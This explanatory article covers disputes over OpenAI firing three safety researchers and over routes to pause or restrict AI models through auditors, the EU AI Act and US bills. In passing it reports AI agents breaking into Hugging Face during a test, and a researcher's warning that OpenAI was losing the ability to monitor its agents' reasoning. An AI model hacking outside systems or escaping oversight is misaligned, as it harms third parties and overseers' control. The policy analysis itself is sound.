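OpenAI says an investigation found that the three researchers had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns and that the breach went beyond what they had described. It declined to give details, saying it generally keeps employment matters private.

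The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces a post in which Korbak gives a different account. He wrote that OpenAI told him, only orally, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, without specifying what he had said or when. He added that talking to METR was his job. He believes OpenAI really fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said the company had implied that he leaked its intellectual property, which he denies.

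According to the Wall Street Journal, which has the fullest account, OpenAI began looking for the source of a leak after a news site published details of its latest model's design in September. Balesni said the investigators suspected Greenblatt and asked to see the researchers' messages to him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Some of those chats had been set to disappear, which Balesni and Korbak say OpenAI cited as a reason for dismissing them. A spokeswoman said the company hadn't approved Signal for such use, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals.

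Greenblatt denies leaking anything confidential to the news site, and all three researchers deny sharing OpenAI's secrets with anyone outside the company. Wang's case seems to be partly separate. She said the company told her that she had repeatedly opened an executive's e-mail. She said she had asked OpenAI to remove her access to it nearly a year earlier, and that she had opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. The spokeswoman said the access itself was not the problem.

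OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. A company is entitled to dismiss someone who leaks its designs. But even if OpenAI was justified, the dismissals can discourage other employees from talking to outside groups, because employees who don't know which rule their colleagues broke can't be sure they're following it. Korbak reported that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to such groups.

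He wants companies to write clear rules on how staff may deal with auditors. A day before its agreement with Anthropic became public, METR proposed that developers should allow private interviews with staff. Election observers likewise ask host countries to guarantee that nobody will punish the people who help them. An evaluator's claim to information is of little use if the only people who can supply it have no protection.

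### Stops that the companies control

So far, the companies themselves have imposed the effective stops. OpenAI paused training its newest models on 28 September after further incidents, its second such pause in three months, according to The Insider's *OpenAI уволила трех исследователей безопасности ИИ за «нарушение доверия»*. It also cancelled the launch of its GPT-6.1 Astra model over safety concerns, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*.

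OpenAI's board also has a Safety and Security Committee, which can delay a release until the company has dealt with the committee's concerns. The three dismissed researchers wrote to it. Unlike METR, the committee has power over releases, and because it is part of the board, it outranks the managers who want to launch. But it depends on those managers for much of its information, and its members owe their seats to the company. A good arrangement would give the committee the evaluators' full, unredacted findings and require it to respond to them in writing by a fixed date.

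Jonas Schuett, a researcher on AI governance, suggested in 2023 that a developer's contract with an outside auditor could give the auditor the right to order a pause. Unlike a clinical trial's monitoring board, the auditor could then halt a training run or a launch on agreed grounds, without waiting for a new law.

The contract would have to settle the same points as any other right to pause, and also deal with a company that ignores the pause. If a one-week delay would cost a developer $200 million and the contract's penalty for ignoring a pause is $50 million, the developer saves $150 million by ignoring it. The auditor could ask a court to enforce the pause instead of the payment, but a training run might be over before the court ruled.

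The larger problem is that the company can back out, as it can from the contracts that *Who Can Say No?* proposes. Such a clause is most useful when a company wants to bind itself in advance, for example because it expects commercial pressure just before a launch, and it has no effect on a company that never signs.

### From an alert to a restriction in the European Union

The EU's AI Act sets out a legal route from noticing a danger to taking a model off the market. It starts with a scientific panel of independent experts who advise the Commission's AI Office. (This is a different body from the UN's panel.)

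1. Under Article 90, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it belongs in the Act's strictest category, models with systemic risk. The alert must give the facts and the panel's reasons.
2. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and other information from the model's provider. The panel can ask it to do so where the panel needs the information for its own work.
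3. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself if the documents aren't enough to judge compliance, or in order to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint outside experts, including members of the panel, and demand access to the model and its source code.
4. Under Article 93, the Commission can require the provider to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can order measures to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern.

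The Act describes these last measures as requests, but a provider that ignores one can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may open a dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers commitments during that dialogue, the Commission can make them binding.

Under the EU AI Act, an alert from the scientific panel allows the Commission to act but doesn't oblige it to. A panel member could help raise the alert, test the model for the AI Office and prove that it is dangerous, and would still have no power to withdraw the model from the market.

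The panel's ability to alert the Commission could make an embedded evaluator's work more valuable. If METR reported a danger and the company redacted the evidence, the panel could cite the report in an alert. The Commission could then probably obtain the redacted pages under Article 91. This would give the evidence to a regulator able to act on it without revealing it to the company's competitors.

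The Act's main gap concerns models that a company uses only internally. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were part of a test, and withdrawing a model from the market doesn't stop the company from using it internally. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing entirely, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026).

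The Commission has been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026. By mid-October it had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, perhaps that month. Even if it opened them, a restriction under Article 93 would still be several steps away.

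### American proposals

US federal law has no equivalent route. In June 2026, Amodei called for the government to have the power to block releases. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three major proposals that members of Congress had put forward by early December. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, but none is law.

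Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House in July. Under the bill, the government would license "independent verification organisations" to test whether companies meet safety criteria, as CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) explains. Andrew Freedman, whose nonprofit Fathom proposed the idea and helped draft the bill, argues that without government oversight, evaluators could come to depend on the big companies for revenue and start approving everything. OpenAI supports the provision. However, Trahan's revised version sets no binding federal safety standards, so a regulator who wanted to block a model might have to argue about what counts as dangerous as well as prove that the model is dangerous.

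Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. In Baum and Laux's terms, that would make the regulator a gate. A regulator that can only block a model is a switch, and if it is busy, short of staff or unsure, the release goes ahead. With a gate, delay protects the public but costs the company money, so the company has a strong reason to hand over its evidence early. However, a gate also lets an understaffed regulator hold up a sound model for months.

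The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, comes closest to connecting the people who monitor AI with the people who can intervene. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could report to a regulator with power over the model. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. These limits could apply before release, while a model is still in training or used only by its developer, which is when the Hugging Face incident happened. Most of the measures would take 18 months to start.

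California acted first, in September, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on independent verification. One sets up a framework for verification organisations and the other a state register of AI auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI supported both bills. A register can help keep out auditors who are incompetent or have conflicts of interest, but being listed doesn't entitle an auditor to halt a model. The state would have to let a regulator act on the auditors' findings, and none of the three federal proposals would prevent it from going further than Congress does.
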